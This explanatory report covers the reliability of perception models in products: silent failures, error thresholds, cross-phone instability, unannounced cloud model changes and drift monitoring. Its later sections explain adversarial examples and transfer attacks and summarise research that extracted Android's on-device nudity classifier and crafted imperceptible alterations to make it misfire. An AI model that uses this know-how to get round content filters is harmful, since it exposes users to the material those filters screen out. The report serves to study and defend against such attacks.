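# Robustness of AI perception models in commercial software: attack exposure, low-overhead safeguards and reliability engineering

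## What changes when part of a product is learned from data?

A perception model is software that turns raw input, such as an image or audio, into labels, positions or scores. It learns how to do this from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Such models are used in phones to sort photographs, in cars to find pedestrians, and in security cameras to raise alarms. Robustness is how well a model keeps giving useful answers when conditions differ from those its makers tested, such as a dimmer room, a new camera, an updated software library, or someone trying to make it fail.

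In commercial software, the model is usually only one part of the product. Other code prepares its input and acts on its output, usually within tight limits on time, memory and battery. In *From Models to Systems* (2025), a chapter of the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner advises engineers to treat every learned model as an unreliable function that will sometimes return something unexpected, and to design the rest of the product to account for this.

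### One picture, from arrival to blur

Google offers a phone feature that blurs nude pictures in a messaging app until the recipient chooses to look. According to its help page, the phone checks the pictures itself, and neither the pictures nor the results go to Google's servers. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) reverse-engineered a feature of this kind in *Breaking SafetyCore*, in enough detail to trace how it processes a picture.

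The picture arrives as a compressed file. Ordinary code unpacks it and shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. This step, called preprocessing, has to match what the developers did when they built the model. Kästner's chapter *Deploying a Model* gives the example of code that changes the order of the colours. The model still receives the right number of valid values and returns an answer, but the picture those values represent is unlike anything in its training data.

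A model reaches the phone as a data file, rather than as instructions for the processor like a conventional program. The file contains a list of mathematical operations, called layers, and the numbers they use, called parameters. A separate program, the inference engine, reads the file and does the arithmetic. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of on-device AI security, describe how the engine also divides the work among the chips available on the phone, which may include a general processor, a graphics chip or a dedicated AI chip. Developers often quantize the model beforehand, storing its parameters at lower precision so that it runs faster and takes less memory.

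The engine outputs four scores between 0 and 1. When Guyomard and colleagues tested explicit pictures, some of the scores rose above 0.5; with harmless pictures, all four stayed below. Ordinary software then handles the scores. If a score passes the cutoff, the app blurs the picture and shows a warning, but the user can still tap through to see it.

The parameters come from training. Developers collect pictures labeled with the right answers and define a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong the model's output is. A training program calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, adjusts each one slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times. After training, the parameters stay fixed. Running the model on a new picture is called inference. Developers never specify what a nude picture looks like, so the model learns whatever patterns in the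 training pictures went along with the label, relevant or not.

### Correct only at some rate

Kästner compares the descriptions of two functions. The first function computes tax deductions, and its documentation cites the section of the tax code that settles every case. Another programmer could write that function from the description alone, and a tester could check it. The second has only the one-line description "Return the text spoken within the audio file," which states a purpose but gives a tester no way to decide when an imperfect transcript is good enough.

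Errors are harder to define for sensitive images because people disagree about the right answer. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) reports a test of three nudity classifiers on contemporary artworks that had faced censorship. Depending on the classifier, 21.5% to 47.9% of these works were labelled unsafe, as were 7.4% to 35.8% of nudes from the WikiArt collection. These labels count as errors only because the researchers decided beforehand that all artistic nudity is safe. A maker of children's phones might decide otherwise, and the same labels would then be correct.

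Newer detectors have not made the line between safe and unsafe images any sharper. *MONET* (2026) used three detectors to remove sexual content from its large collection of captioned images. It found a gradual progression from safe to unsafe images and set the cutoff for its own detector by hand. Images in one score range of a second detector were mostly mild or harmless, and the nudity in them tended to be in sculptures and paintings.

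Developers therefore ask how often the component is right, and on which pictures, rather than whether it is correct. Software engineers disagree about how big a change this is. Kästner points out that complete specifications were always rare in practice and that engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable parts. That seems right, provided someone builds the other parts that keep the system safe. Kästner's textbook borrows an example from Geoff Hulten, a smart toaster that learns how long to toast. Better training will reduce the number of burnt slices but never eliminate them, while a hard limit on toasting time or a cheap thermal fuse will prevent a fire whatever the model outputs.

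### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The threshold is the cutoff that turns a score into an action. A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless picture that the app blurs. A false negative, or miss, is a sensitive picture that it fails to blur. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures this trade-off for one sensitive-image classifier. The researchers moved the threshold in small steps and counted errors on two image collections, one of nudity only and one that mixed safe images with nudity, violence and firearms.

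| Threshold | Misses, nudity only | Misses, mixed set | False alarms, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.6% |
| 0.52 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 43.7% |
| 0.53 | 10.8% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| 0.54 | 40.4% | 23.1% | 3.6% |
| 0.55 | 40.4% | 38.4% | 2.0% |

The direction is clear, but the exact sizes for the mixed set are less certain. With the 237 safe and 205 unsafe pictures described, the error rates in the top row would imply an accuracy of about 71%, but the researchers report 50.7%. The percentages may have been calculated from a different base than usual. Even so, raising the threshold by only 0.02, from 0.52 to 0.54, increases the share of nudity missed from one in 200 to two in five.

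The scores in this table measure a length in the model's internal representation of the picture, so 0.53 does not mean a 53% chance. Many other models do produce scores that look like probabilities. For those, Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* warns against the obvious cutoff of 0.5 when one kind of error is worse than the other or one class is much rarer.

When sensitive pictures are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it flags one. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 pictures that a user receives are sensitive, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It blurs 95 sensitive pictures and 198 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the blurs are mistakes. That may well be acceptable for a blur that a tap removes, particularly on a child's phone, but the same model and threshold would be a poor basis for locking someone's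 account.

### Failure without an error message

When ordinary code breaks, it often crashes or returns an error code, and the surrounding software can respond. But when a learned component misreads a picture, it returns a score in the usual format and the product keeps running. *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-learning systems, calls this silent failure. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues, 2020) describes how it affects the code around the model. Programmers know how to handle an exception, but a response of "dog, 0.792" for a picture of a cat doesn't raise one, and a rule that accepts any score above 0.7 will accept it.

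*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) counted how often a car's perception model failed without warning in a driving simulator. The model had to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. It met this requirement 99% of the time in 100 ordinary scenes. In another 100 scenes with heavy rain, fog, low sun or partly hidden pedestrians, it failed in 31, and the system gave no internal sign of trouble in any of them. The researchers designed the second set around known weaknesses, so the 31% does not estimate how often this would happen on a road.

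The failures differ in how easily they could be detected. When a mailbox hid part of one pedestrian, the model's confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. The drop was visible in the output, but no other component was reading it. Another pedestrian vanished from the output for 12 frames during 1.5 seconds of glare, which a program that remembers earlier frames can notice. In two other runs, the model labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. A runtime monitor, a separate check that runs beside the model, has a fair chance of catching the first two kinds of failure but very little chance of catching the third unless someone anticipated that mislabelling.

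### Three places to run the model

A maker can run the model on its own servers, send each picture to another company's cloud interface, or put the model on the customer's device.

| | Own server | Another company's cloud interface | Customer's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Network trip, then fast inference | Network trip, then fast inference | No network trip; speed varies by phone |
| Privacy | Pictures reach the maker | Pictures reach a supplier | Pictures can stay on the device |
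| Running cost | Maker pays for the hardware | Maker pays the supplier's fees | Customer's battery and storage |
| Control of model and updates | Maker, at any time | Supplier | Maker issues updates; devices get them late or never |
| What an outsider can reach | Answers to queries | Answers to queries | The model file |

*Robust AI* gives rough latencies of 100 milliseconds for a distant data centre and under 10 for processing close to the source. Local processing doesn't always save time, since phones often compute more slowly than servers. How much the delay matters also depends on the feature. According to Kästner, people notice a delay in video at about 20 milliseconds, so a translation that must stay aligned with a moving street sign cannot wait for a server. Blurring an incoming message is less urgent and can be done on a server.

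The blurring feature needs to run on the phone for privacy, since few people would accept a service that uploads every private picture to check it for nudity. But the maker then loses control over who can study the model. Anyone with the phone can in principle access the model file, and Kästner notes that crafting a malicious input is much easier with access to the model's internals than by repeatedly querying a server. Updates are also harder because users resist constant large downloads. Facebook limited its app updates to one every two weeks for this reason, while it changed models and code on its servers far more often.

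The cloud interface requires the least expertise from the product's maker and gives it the least control. In 2020, Cummaudo and colleagues found that developers could not request a particular version of a vision service's model, so an application's results might change even if its own code did not.

Real products can fit more than one of these columns. The classifier that Guyomard and colleagues examined is part of the phone's operating system, and messaging apps use it as a shared service. An app's developer gets the privacy of local processing, but the platform's owner decides when the model changes. Other products use both local and cloud models. A voice-activated speaker, for example, detects its wake phrase with a small local model and sends only what follows to a larger model in the cloud.

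### Why a small, chosen change can flip the answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer, often with a change too slight for a person to see. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates early instances of such attacks to 1988. In 2004, researchers showed that adversarial examples exist for the simple learned classifiers used in spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently published an effective way to produce them for neural networks.

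A toy detector shows how this is possible. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture by a weight, adds up the results to get a total $t$, and converts that to a score with $1/(1+e^{-t})$. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain picture has a total of −3, which gives a score of 0.05. Then every colour value is changed by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice. If the changes go up and down at random, they nearly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.015, which barely affects the score. If each change instead goes in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 0.01 × 150,528 / 255, or about 5.9, and the score rises to 0.95.

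Both pictures differ from the original by the same amount at every point, but the second change is nearly 400 times as effective (the square root of 150,528) because someone chose its direction. Real networks are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but Guyomard and colleagues explain their weakness in essentially the same way. The networks have very many inputs, and a gradient indicates which way to push each one. Training uses the same calculation, but applies it to the parameters instead of the picture. The difference between random and chosen changes also explains why a model can pass any number of tests with random noise and still be easy to fool on purpose.

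How an attacker finds the direction depends on what the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data. Much of the literature uses the term more loosely for an attack by anyone who has the model's parameters. The looser sense is more useful for products, because someone who copies a model off a phone gets the parameters but almost never the training data. Under the NIST definitions, that person's attack would be gray-box.

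A black-box attack works without access to the model's internals. The attacker submits inputs and observes the outputs, which may be scores or only the final label. This requires queries, which a server's operator can count and limit. A transfer attack avoids most of these queries because the attacker prepares the altered input on a different model they already have, then uses it against the target. This can work because models trained for the same task often draw similar boundaries between categories. Vassilev and colleagues see a hint of this in the finding that a single fixed disturbance, added to most images, can mislead networks of several different designs.

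### Variation, change and attack

A model can miss a nude picture for different reasons. The picture may have been hard to classify, for example because it was dark or oddly cropped. This is ordinary variation in the inputs, and a maker can estimate how often it causes misses by testing on pictures like the ones customers receive. Or the system may have changed, because a supplier retrained the model, an update altered the preprocessing, or a quantized version behaves a little differently from the original. These failures begin on a particular day, and comparing answers before and after the change will reveal many of them.

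The third origin is a person who altered the picture on purpose. A failure rate means little here unless it is reported with what the attacker knew and how much effort the attack took, because the attacker chooses inputs that work. Vassilev and colleagues exclude ordinary inaccuracy from their catalogue of attacks. *Robust AI* puts hardware faults in a class of their own, but it also separates malicious input from a changing environment.

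To tell the three apart afterward, a developer needs the original picture and the versions of the model and the preprocessing code. If a feature sends no pictures or results off the phone, as promised, the developer won't have the picture unless a user chooses to report the mistake.

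## Why do the answers change when the application's code has not?

A trained model applies the same arithmetic to every picture, so an unchanged model file should give the same answer whenever it receives the same input. In products, answers change for two main reasons. The input may differ because another camera took the picture or other software processed it before it reached the model. The model itself may also change because the company that runs it installed a new one. Developers who ship their own model inside an app mostly have to worry about cameras, while those who use a model through a cloud API also have to worry about the provider replacing it.

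### One bottle, five phones

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, measured how much a classifier's answers change when only the phone taking the photo changes. They mounted five phones (made by Samsung, Apple, LG, HTC and Motorola) facing a screen in a room closed to outside light. The screen showed images from a set of 1,537 pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks, and each phone photographed the same images from the same five angles. They then ran all the photos through one copy of MobileNetV2, a small image classifier designed for phones, and checked its labels by hand.

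The model's accuracy was similar on all five phones, between 59% and 64%. But for 14% to 17% of the images, it gave a correct label to at least one phone's photo and a clearly wrong label to at least one other's. Cidon and colleagues call this instability. They leave out images that the model got wrong on all five phones, even if it gave five different wrong labels, because it is hard to say which wrong answer is worse. The measure therefore understates how often the answers differ.

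Accuracy does not reveal the problem because it measures how many pictures a model gets right, not which ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 pictures right on each of two phones. If they are the same 60 pictures, instability is zero. If only 20 pictures are right on both phones, the other 80 are right on one and wrong on the other, but accuracy is still 60% on each phone.

Some of the disagreement is ordinary camera noise. The Samsung phone took two photos of a water bottle about a second apart, with nobody touching it, and the model labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". But instability was much lower within a single phone than between phones. The model had low confidence on most of the unstable images, so a small disturbance could change the label. For a noticeable group, however, the model was very confident with one phone's photo and unsure with another's, so a product that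 discards low-confidence answers would still show different results to customers with different phones.

### Between the lens and the model

A phone's image signal processor, which is part chip and part software, corrects the colours and reduces the noise in the sensor's raw data. The phone then compresses the result into a file. To separate the effects of these steps, Cidon and colleagues took raw photos from the Samsung phone and the iPhone and varied one step at a time. They tested processors and operating systems separately by loading the same stored pictures onto five other phones.

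| What varied | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.7% |
| Program that converted the raw photo | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
| Phone's processor and operating system | not given | 0.64% |

The rows overlap, so they do not add up to the total. The figure for camera processing is the least direct, because no phone that the researchers knew of gives access to its whole processing chain. They used two desktop programs, Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick, as stand-ins. The model was nearly five percentage points less accurate on Photoshop's versions, so part of the 14% comes from the model doing worse on one program's images overall. Real phones may differ from each other by more or less than these two programs do.

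JPEG decoding explains the last row. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones agreed with each other and differed slightly from the other three. Digital fingerprints of the loaded pictures showed that these two phones decoded JPEG files differently. The instability disappeared in a repeat test with PNG files, which lose no detail, so the choice of processor made no measurable difference to the answers in this experiment. An app that includes its own JPEG decoder could probably remove even the 0.64%.

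### Training a model to ignore the phone

The same researchers also tried to make the model steadier by fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train a finished model on new examples. They extended the loss function to $L = L_0 + \alpha L_s$, where $L_0$ is the usual penalty for a wrong label, $L_s$ is a penalty for treating two versions of the same picture differently, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second penalty. In the most successful variant, the two versions were a Samsung photo and an iPhone photo of the same object, and $L_s$ was the distance between the model's internal representations of them.

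Instability between the two phones fell to 3.91%, the basis for the paper's headline figure of a 75% reduction. However, ordinary fine-tuning on the Samsung photos, without the extra penalty, was enough to reduce it to 7.22%. The special training removed a bit less than half of what remained. Much of the 75% reduction seems to have come from training the model more on those five kinds of object under those conditions.

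One variant of the training used no iPhone photos and instead randomly distorted the hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and compression of the Samsung photos. Instability fell to 4.52%, compared with 4.22% when training included ten iPhone photos for each kind of object. Although the reduction was smaller, this variant may be more useful to a software maker whose customers own thousands of different phones.

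The team tested two remedies that need no retraining. Taking raw photos and converting them all the same way reduced instability by 11.5% on average, but only two of the five phones could supply raw photos. Counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the top three reduced instability by about 30%. This suits a search tool that can show several suggestions, but it doesn't help a feature that has to decide whether to blur.

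These results all come from one small classifier and photographs of a screen. More recent work in medicine and environmental measurement treats the problem as unsolved. *SCORPION* (2025) tests models on images of the same tissue from five microscope scanners, and reports agreement for the worst of the ten possible pairs of scanners as well as the average. The worst pair matters more because a hospital owns particular scanners, which may agree less well than the average. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026), which uses phone cameras to measure how cloudy water is, warns that a test on one phone does not establish performance on another. It adds that developers who correct for each phone must test the correction on samples not used to set it.

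Its list of causes includes software updates, so even a customer who never changes phones may start sending the model different pictures. For example, *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) reports that iPhones add an artificial noise pattern to portrait photos, and that the iPhone 7 Plus used one pattern under iOS 10 and an unrelated one under iOS 11. An app's developer would have had no reason to notice the change, though the paper is a forensics study and did not test whether it affects any classifier.

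### Eleven months of three cloud services

With a cloud service, the supplier can replace the model. In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) tracked the image-labelling services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months in 2018 and 2019. They used 30 photos taken by one of them, 1,650 from their research group's personal collections, and 5,000 from COCO, a public test set. They sent the two larger sets to the services about every eight days and recorded the labels and confidence scores returned. They refer to the services as A, B and C without identifying which is which.

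The services were mostly steady. The researchers report changes in the top label, the one with the highest confidence, only for service A, where it changed for 16.19% of the 1,650 personal photos and 5.85% of the COCO images. When the top label stayed the same from one round to the next, its confidence changed by at most about 0.00001, which the researchers attribute to noise.

The changes that did occur could easily break an application. In their 2020 paper on guarding against them, Cummaudo and colleagues give examples from one service whose supplier had said little about the changes.

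| Top label in November 2018 | Top label in March 2019 |
|---|---|
| natural foods (0.956) | granny smith (0.986) |
| tennis (0.982) | sports (0.989) |
| girl (0.660) | photography (0.738) |
| neighbourhood (0.925) | blue (0.927) |
| window (0.559) | water transportation (0.984) |

Several of the new labels are defensible, since a picture of tennis is also a picture of sports, but an app that collects its user's tennis photos would no longer find this one. The researchers compared the first and last answers for 6,680 images and found that 331 had changed. The new top label described a different aspect of the picture in 191 cases, was broader in 78, and was narrower in 62.

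An application's output can also change when the confidence for the correct label rises. In November, the top label for one photo was "sheep", with a confidence of 0.9622. By March, the confidence for "sheep" had risen to 0.9816, but the label had dropped to third place and "mammal" was first. Because of this update, code that reads only the first label would have returned "mammal" instead of "sheep".

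Some changes affected only how the labels were written. During the 2019 study, two of the services changed the capitalisation of their labels, and the researchers had to convert all labels to lower case before they could compare rounds. A program that used case-sensitive comparison would have stopped matching the changed labels.

Switching to another supplier does not easily solve the problem. All three services gave the same top label for fewer than 5% of the images in each set. Much of the difference is in vocabulary. For example, two services labelled one photo "people" and the third labelled it "conversation". Even so, a developer who changes supplier has to rewrite and retest whatever depends on the labels.

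Developers can easily overlook all this, because the interface resembles any other web service. In *Interpreting Cloud Computer Vision Pain-Points*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2020) read questions about these services on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and found that the developers asking them had a shallow grasp of how the services work. Some asked what the score in the response meant. Developers who are unsure what a score means are unlikely to check whether its meaning has changed.

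### Better for one customer, worse for another

The 2019 study showed that answers had changed but did not measure whether they had improved or worsened. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compared about 1.76 million predictions from commercial image, speech and text services, collected between 2020 and 2022, with known correct answers. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and test set.

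They queried image-tagging services from Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, EPixel, in October 2020 and again in February 2022. A picture can have several correct tags, so they scored each answer by dividing the number of tags in both the answer and the correct set by the number in either.

Google's service got 1% worse on the PASCAL test set and 3.7% better on MIR, so whether a customer saw better or worse results would have depended on which set their pictures resembled. EPixel's accuracy on COCO fell by more than 20%, and over 70% of its answers on that set changed. It was more accurate than Google's service on COCO in 2020 but less accurate by 2022. Over the same period, its average confidence rose on every test set. Chen and colleagues suspect that the new version discarded correct tags that had low confidence.

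Microsoft's service improved by 10% on COCO, but the gap in its accuracy between the gender groups also widened. The services that read emotions from faces barely changed. On the four test sets for that task, the largest gain was 3 points, for Microsoft's service on one set, and the largest loss was about 1 point, for Google's on another. Accuracy in reading text in images changed relatively little, although many individual answers changed.

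These image-tagging results compare two rounds 16 months apart, so they cannot show when a change happened or how many updates caused it. A product team would want to detect a change sooner.

### Turning a changed answer into an error

Cummaudo and colleagues proposed a guard for this purpose in 2020. It is a proxy server, a program that sits between the application and the cloud service and handles all the traffic between them. It works as follows:

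1. The developer collects pictures typical of the application, labels them by hand, and sets tolerances. These include how many labels may appear or disappear, how far a confidence may move, and which labels must always be present.
2. The proxy sends this benchmark to the cloud service and stores the answers. It then issues a "behaviour token", a code that stands for the service's behaviour at that moment under the developer's rules.
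3. The application attaches the token to every request. If the token matches the proxy's current one, the proxy forwards the picture to the service and returns the answer.
4. On a schedule, perhaps once a day, the proxy sends the benchmark again and compares the new answers with the old. If any difference exceeds the tolerances, the old token stops being valid.
5. The application's next request still carries the old token, so the proxy rejects it with the standard web error 412, "Precondition Failed", along with a description of what changed, such as an expected label that has gone missing.

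The application then has an error to handle, instead of a well-formed answer whose meaning has changed. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical fall detector for care homes, which has problems when its cloud service starts to label some people "child" instead of "person". With the proxy, the developer would learn of the change from an error message rather than from a complaint three months later. The developer can instead set the proxy to pass on the answer and either send a warning or write a log entry.

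The researchers evaluated the design on recorded answers from one service, collected between November 2018 and March 2019. They allowed a change of up to three labels and 0.01 in confidence. For the 331 images that had changed, the proxy reported 1,334 added labels, 1,127 dropped labels and 1,054 changes in confidence, which averaged an increase of about 0.10. (Their 2019 paper had found only tiny movements in confidence, but it compared consecutive rounds and only looked at top labels that stayed the same.)

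This shows that the mechanism detects differences, which nearly follows from its design, but not how many of those differences would have harmed an application. The sheep photo broke the rules because one confidence score rose by 0.0194, and the mechanism would also flag an update that improved the service in every respect. No developers tried the system, and nobody ran it in a live product.

Under the strict setting, a change in one benchmark picture also makes the proxy block every request, including those whose answers are still fine, because the token covers the whole benchmark. A product that uses this setting needs a fallback, such as sending pictures to a person, so that a small drift does not cause an outage.

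Google charged $15 per 10,000 images for tagging in 2022, according to Chen and colleagues. At that price, checking 1,000 pictures every day would cost about $550 a year. It costs more to build the proxy, choose pictures that represent the application, and adjust tolerances until the alarms are worth reading.

### A higher average can still break things

Suppose a supplier tests an update on 10,000 images and finds that accuracy has risen from 95% to 96%. Comparing the two versions picture by picture could give this result:

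| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,350 | 150 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 250 |

The new version corrects 250 old mistakes and makes 150 new ones, for a net gain of 100. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the 150 newly misclassified pictures negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of all the pictures, here 1.5%. The two accuracy figures alone barely constrain this rate, because with 500 errors before and 400 after, the number of negative flips could be anything from 0 to 400.

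Customers are likely to notice the 150 new mistakes far more than the 250 corrections. They have already tested their products on pictures that worked and may have built workarounds for those that didn't. The changes may also be unevenly spread. Suppose 500 of the images are typical of one customer, and the old version got 475 of them right. If 60 of the new mistakes and only 10 of the corrections fall in this group, that customer's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%, even though the supplier can truthfully say that the update improved accuracy overall.

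The example also shows roughly how large a benchmark has to be. If an update breaks 1.5% of pictures, a random sample of 100 has about a 22% chance of containing none of them. With 300 pictures, the chance falls to about 1%. One broken picture is enough to raise an alarm, but estimating how many customers the update affects takes many more pictures.

A company that trains its own model can try to reduce negative flips. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), they are most likely when developers add new categories, because the boundaries between categories then lie closer to pictures that the old model classified by a wide margin. The paper's training method reduced flips on two standard image collections while keeping or improving overall accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes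 how an update can also make a model vulnerable to attack on particular inputs where the old one resisted it, so a company that tested for attacks before the update needs to test again afterwards. Customers of a cloud service can't retrain the model and have to rely on testing.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured the same effect in current commercial models, using text rather than images. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions from three test sets, covering specialist knowledge, difficult mathematics and following instructions. They asked each model every question 50 times, because language models' answers often vary between tries. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

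On every test set, each of the three possible upgrades made answers reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, while answers improved on 11.3% of the questions and got worse on 8.3%. Xu and Wu chose these test sets because the models were often inconsistent on them, so the shares would probably be lower for routine work.

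One of their results resembles the problem with capital letters. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 under marking that allowed small differences in format. The newer model followed the instructions about as well but formatted its replies less exactly. A person might not care, but a program that requires an exact format would still fail.

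### Versions that expire

The obvious protection is version pinning, in which the customer requests a named version and the supplier promises not to change it. Cummaudo and colleagues recommended this to vision services in 2019. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* first list a choice of versions for the labelling model in October 2020.

Google announced a new labelling model in August 2024 and a new model for SafeSearch, its detector of explicit images, in December 2024. In both cases, customers could test the new model for 90 days by requesting "builtin/latest", while everyone else continued to get the old one. The new model then became the default, and customers who needed more time could request "builtin/legacy" for another 90 days. A customer who reads the release notes therefore has about six months to adapt, but cannot keep the old model after that. Other customers get the new model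 after three months.

A provider can also return the default to an older model. Google switched its text-recognition service to a new model on May 2, 2022, went back to the old one by May 5 because of a bug, and had switched to the new one again by May 20. An application that used the default could have given different answers after each of these three changes, all within three weeks.

Even an improved model may require new thresholds. Google Cloud warned in its *Service announcements* (2021) that a new text-recognition model would distribute its confidence scores differently, and it published graphs of the error rates at each threshold for both the old and new models. Raising the threshold from 0.52 to 0.54 greatly increased misses with the sensitive-image classifier described earlier. If an update lowered all that classifier's scores by 0.02, an application that kept its threshold at 0.52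 would see the same increase, even though the model would still rank the pictures in the same order.

Other suppliers promise less. Sightengine, which sells image moderation, lists new features and categories in its *API Changelog*, but states there that internal improvements to accuracy "happen frequently and are not documented here." Documented changes can also affect applications. In April 2026, the company announced a separate category for images from the Kling family of AI generators, which its detector had previously put under "other". An application that counted or blocked images in "other" would have needed a code change.

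### Checking whether a version really stays the same

Even with a fixed version name, customers rely on the provider's promise not to change the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to check this for language models. Some services return each token, or piece of text, with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely alternatives. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, but their averages shift when the model changes. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour, requested one token in return, and compared each day's probabilities with the previous day's.

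The researchers monitored 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were in the 19 OpenAI services they followed, and 34 involved models whose parameters are public, which customers might expect to be especially stable. The researchers contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one said it made changes regularly. The changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software underneath it.

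At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two established methods. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large marketplace returned the probabilities these checks need. Image services usually return scores, so a developer could try a similar check by sending a few fixed pictures and comparing the scores to every available decimal place. In the 2019 study, the confidence of an unchanged top label varied so little between rounds that a jump of even 0.001 would have stood out. Such a jump would show only that something had changed, and the developer would then need the larger benchmark to find out whether it mattered.

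Recent evidence on images comes largely from multimodal chatbots, which accept pictures as well as text. *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* (Aydogan, Köksal and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots on the same 300 X-rays in December 2025 and again a month later, asking whether each X-ray showed a broken bone. The named release of each model was the same both times. ChatGPT-5.2 switched between right and wrong on 12 X-rays, Gemini 3 Pro on 19, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 32.

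These counts don't fit the accuracies in the same paper. ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.8%, which would be a net loss of about 16 X-rays, but the counts show a net loss of only 4, with 8 becoming wrong and 4 becoming right. Stability seems to depend heavily on the model and the task. *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy*, another 2026 study of X-ray images, found nearly perfect agreement between repeated tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but only moderate to substantial agreement for ChatGPT-5.

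Aydogan and colleagues asked about each X-ray only once on each occasion, through the public websites, so they could not tell whether changed answers came from an unannounced update or from the models' ordinary randomness. Repeating each question several times on the same day would have shown how often each chatbot's answers differ without an update. Only disagreement beyond that level would point to an update.

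## What does a maker expose by putting the model on customers' devices?

A developer who ships a model inside an app decides when that model changes, which avoids the unexpected changes that customers of a cloud service face. But everyone who installs the app has a copy of the model, and anyone with the file can run it as often as they like without the developer knowing.

### What researchers recovered from SafetyCore

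Google's messaging app blurs pictures using a nudity classifier in SafetyCore, a service that Google added to Android in November 2024. Guyomard and colleagues examined the classifier on a Pixel 6 running Android 15. The model file was stored unencrypted among the service's downloaded files, and they recovered all of it, including the layers and parameters. From the model's structure and its outputs on test pictures, they also worked out its type of task and the loss function its developers had probably used.

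This was enough to calculate which small changes to a picture would raise or lower the model's scores. The researchers altered three harmless pictures in ways that people would not notice and sent them to an Android phone. Google Messages blurred all three and warned that they might be explicit. The researchers say an attacker can just as easily alter an explicit picture so that the app shows it without a blur, but they did not show an example, for ethical reasons.

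An attacker who can do both controls the filter's false alarms and its misses. The published evidence consists of three pictures, all of them false alarms, with no success rate, which is too little to establish the paper's conclusion that anyone can bypass the filter whatever the picture. Misses may also be somewhat harder to cause, because all four of the model's scores have to stay low, whereas one high score seems to be enough for a blur. The conditions also favoured the attack, because the altered pictures were already the size the model expects and no lossy compression had removed part of the alteration. The claim is still plausible, because the calculation is the same for causing misses as for causing false alarms.

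Once the researchers had extracted and converted the model, the attack required fewer than 30 lines of code and no contact with Google's servers. An altered picture may stop working when Google replaces the model, but an attacker could then extract the new one.

The researchers tried to reconstruct typical training pictures from the model but failed. Success would have been a serious privacy problem, given the subject. They suspect that the pictures in each category vary too much for reconstruction to work.

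### Why a model file is easier to reuse than a program

Anyone who copies a model file can usually load it into another program and run it. The file describes the model's computation in standard layers, because an inference engine supports only a limited set of them. Few engines are widely used, most of those are open source, and each has a recognizable file format. Reusing one function of a compiled program takes more work, because someone has to find where it begins, what input it expects and which other parts of the program it needs.

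Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) surveyed Android apps in *Mind Your Weight(s)* and found directly reusable models in more than 81% of the apps they studied. There is a clear financial motive to copy such models. At the time, one supplier of face-recognition software charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline.

Apps only need inference, so phone model formats don't support the gradient calculations that show attackers how to change a picture to fool the model. Researchers have, however, rebuilt models to support these calculations again. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences, lists a 2024 study of 244 AI models for phones in which attacks on rebuilt models reached 89.03% effectiveness, compared with 10.23% for the earlier approach.

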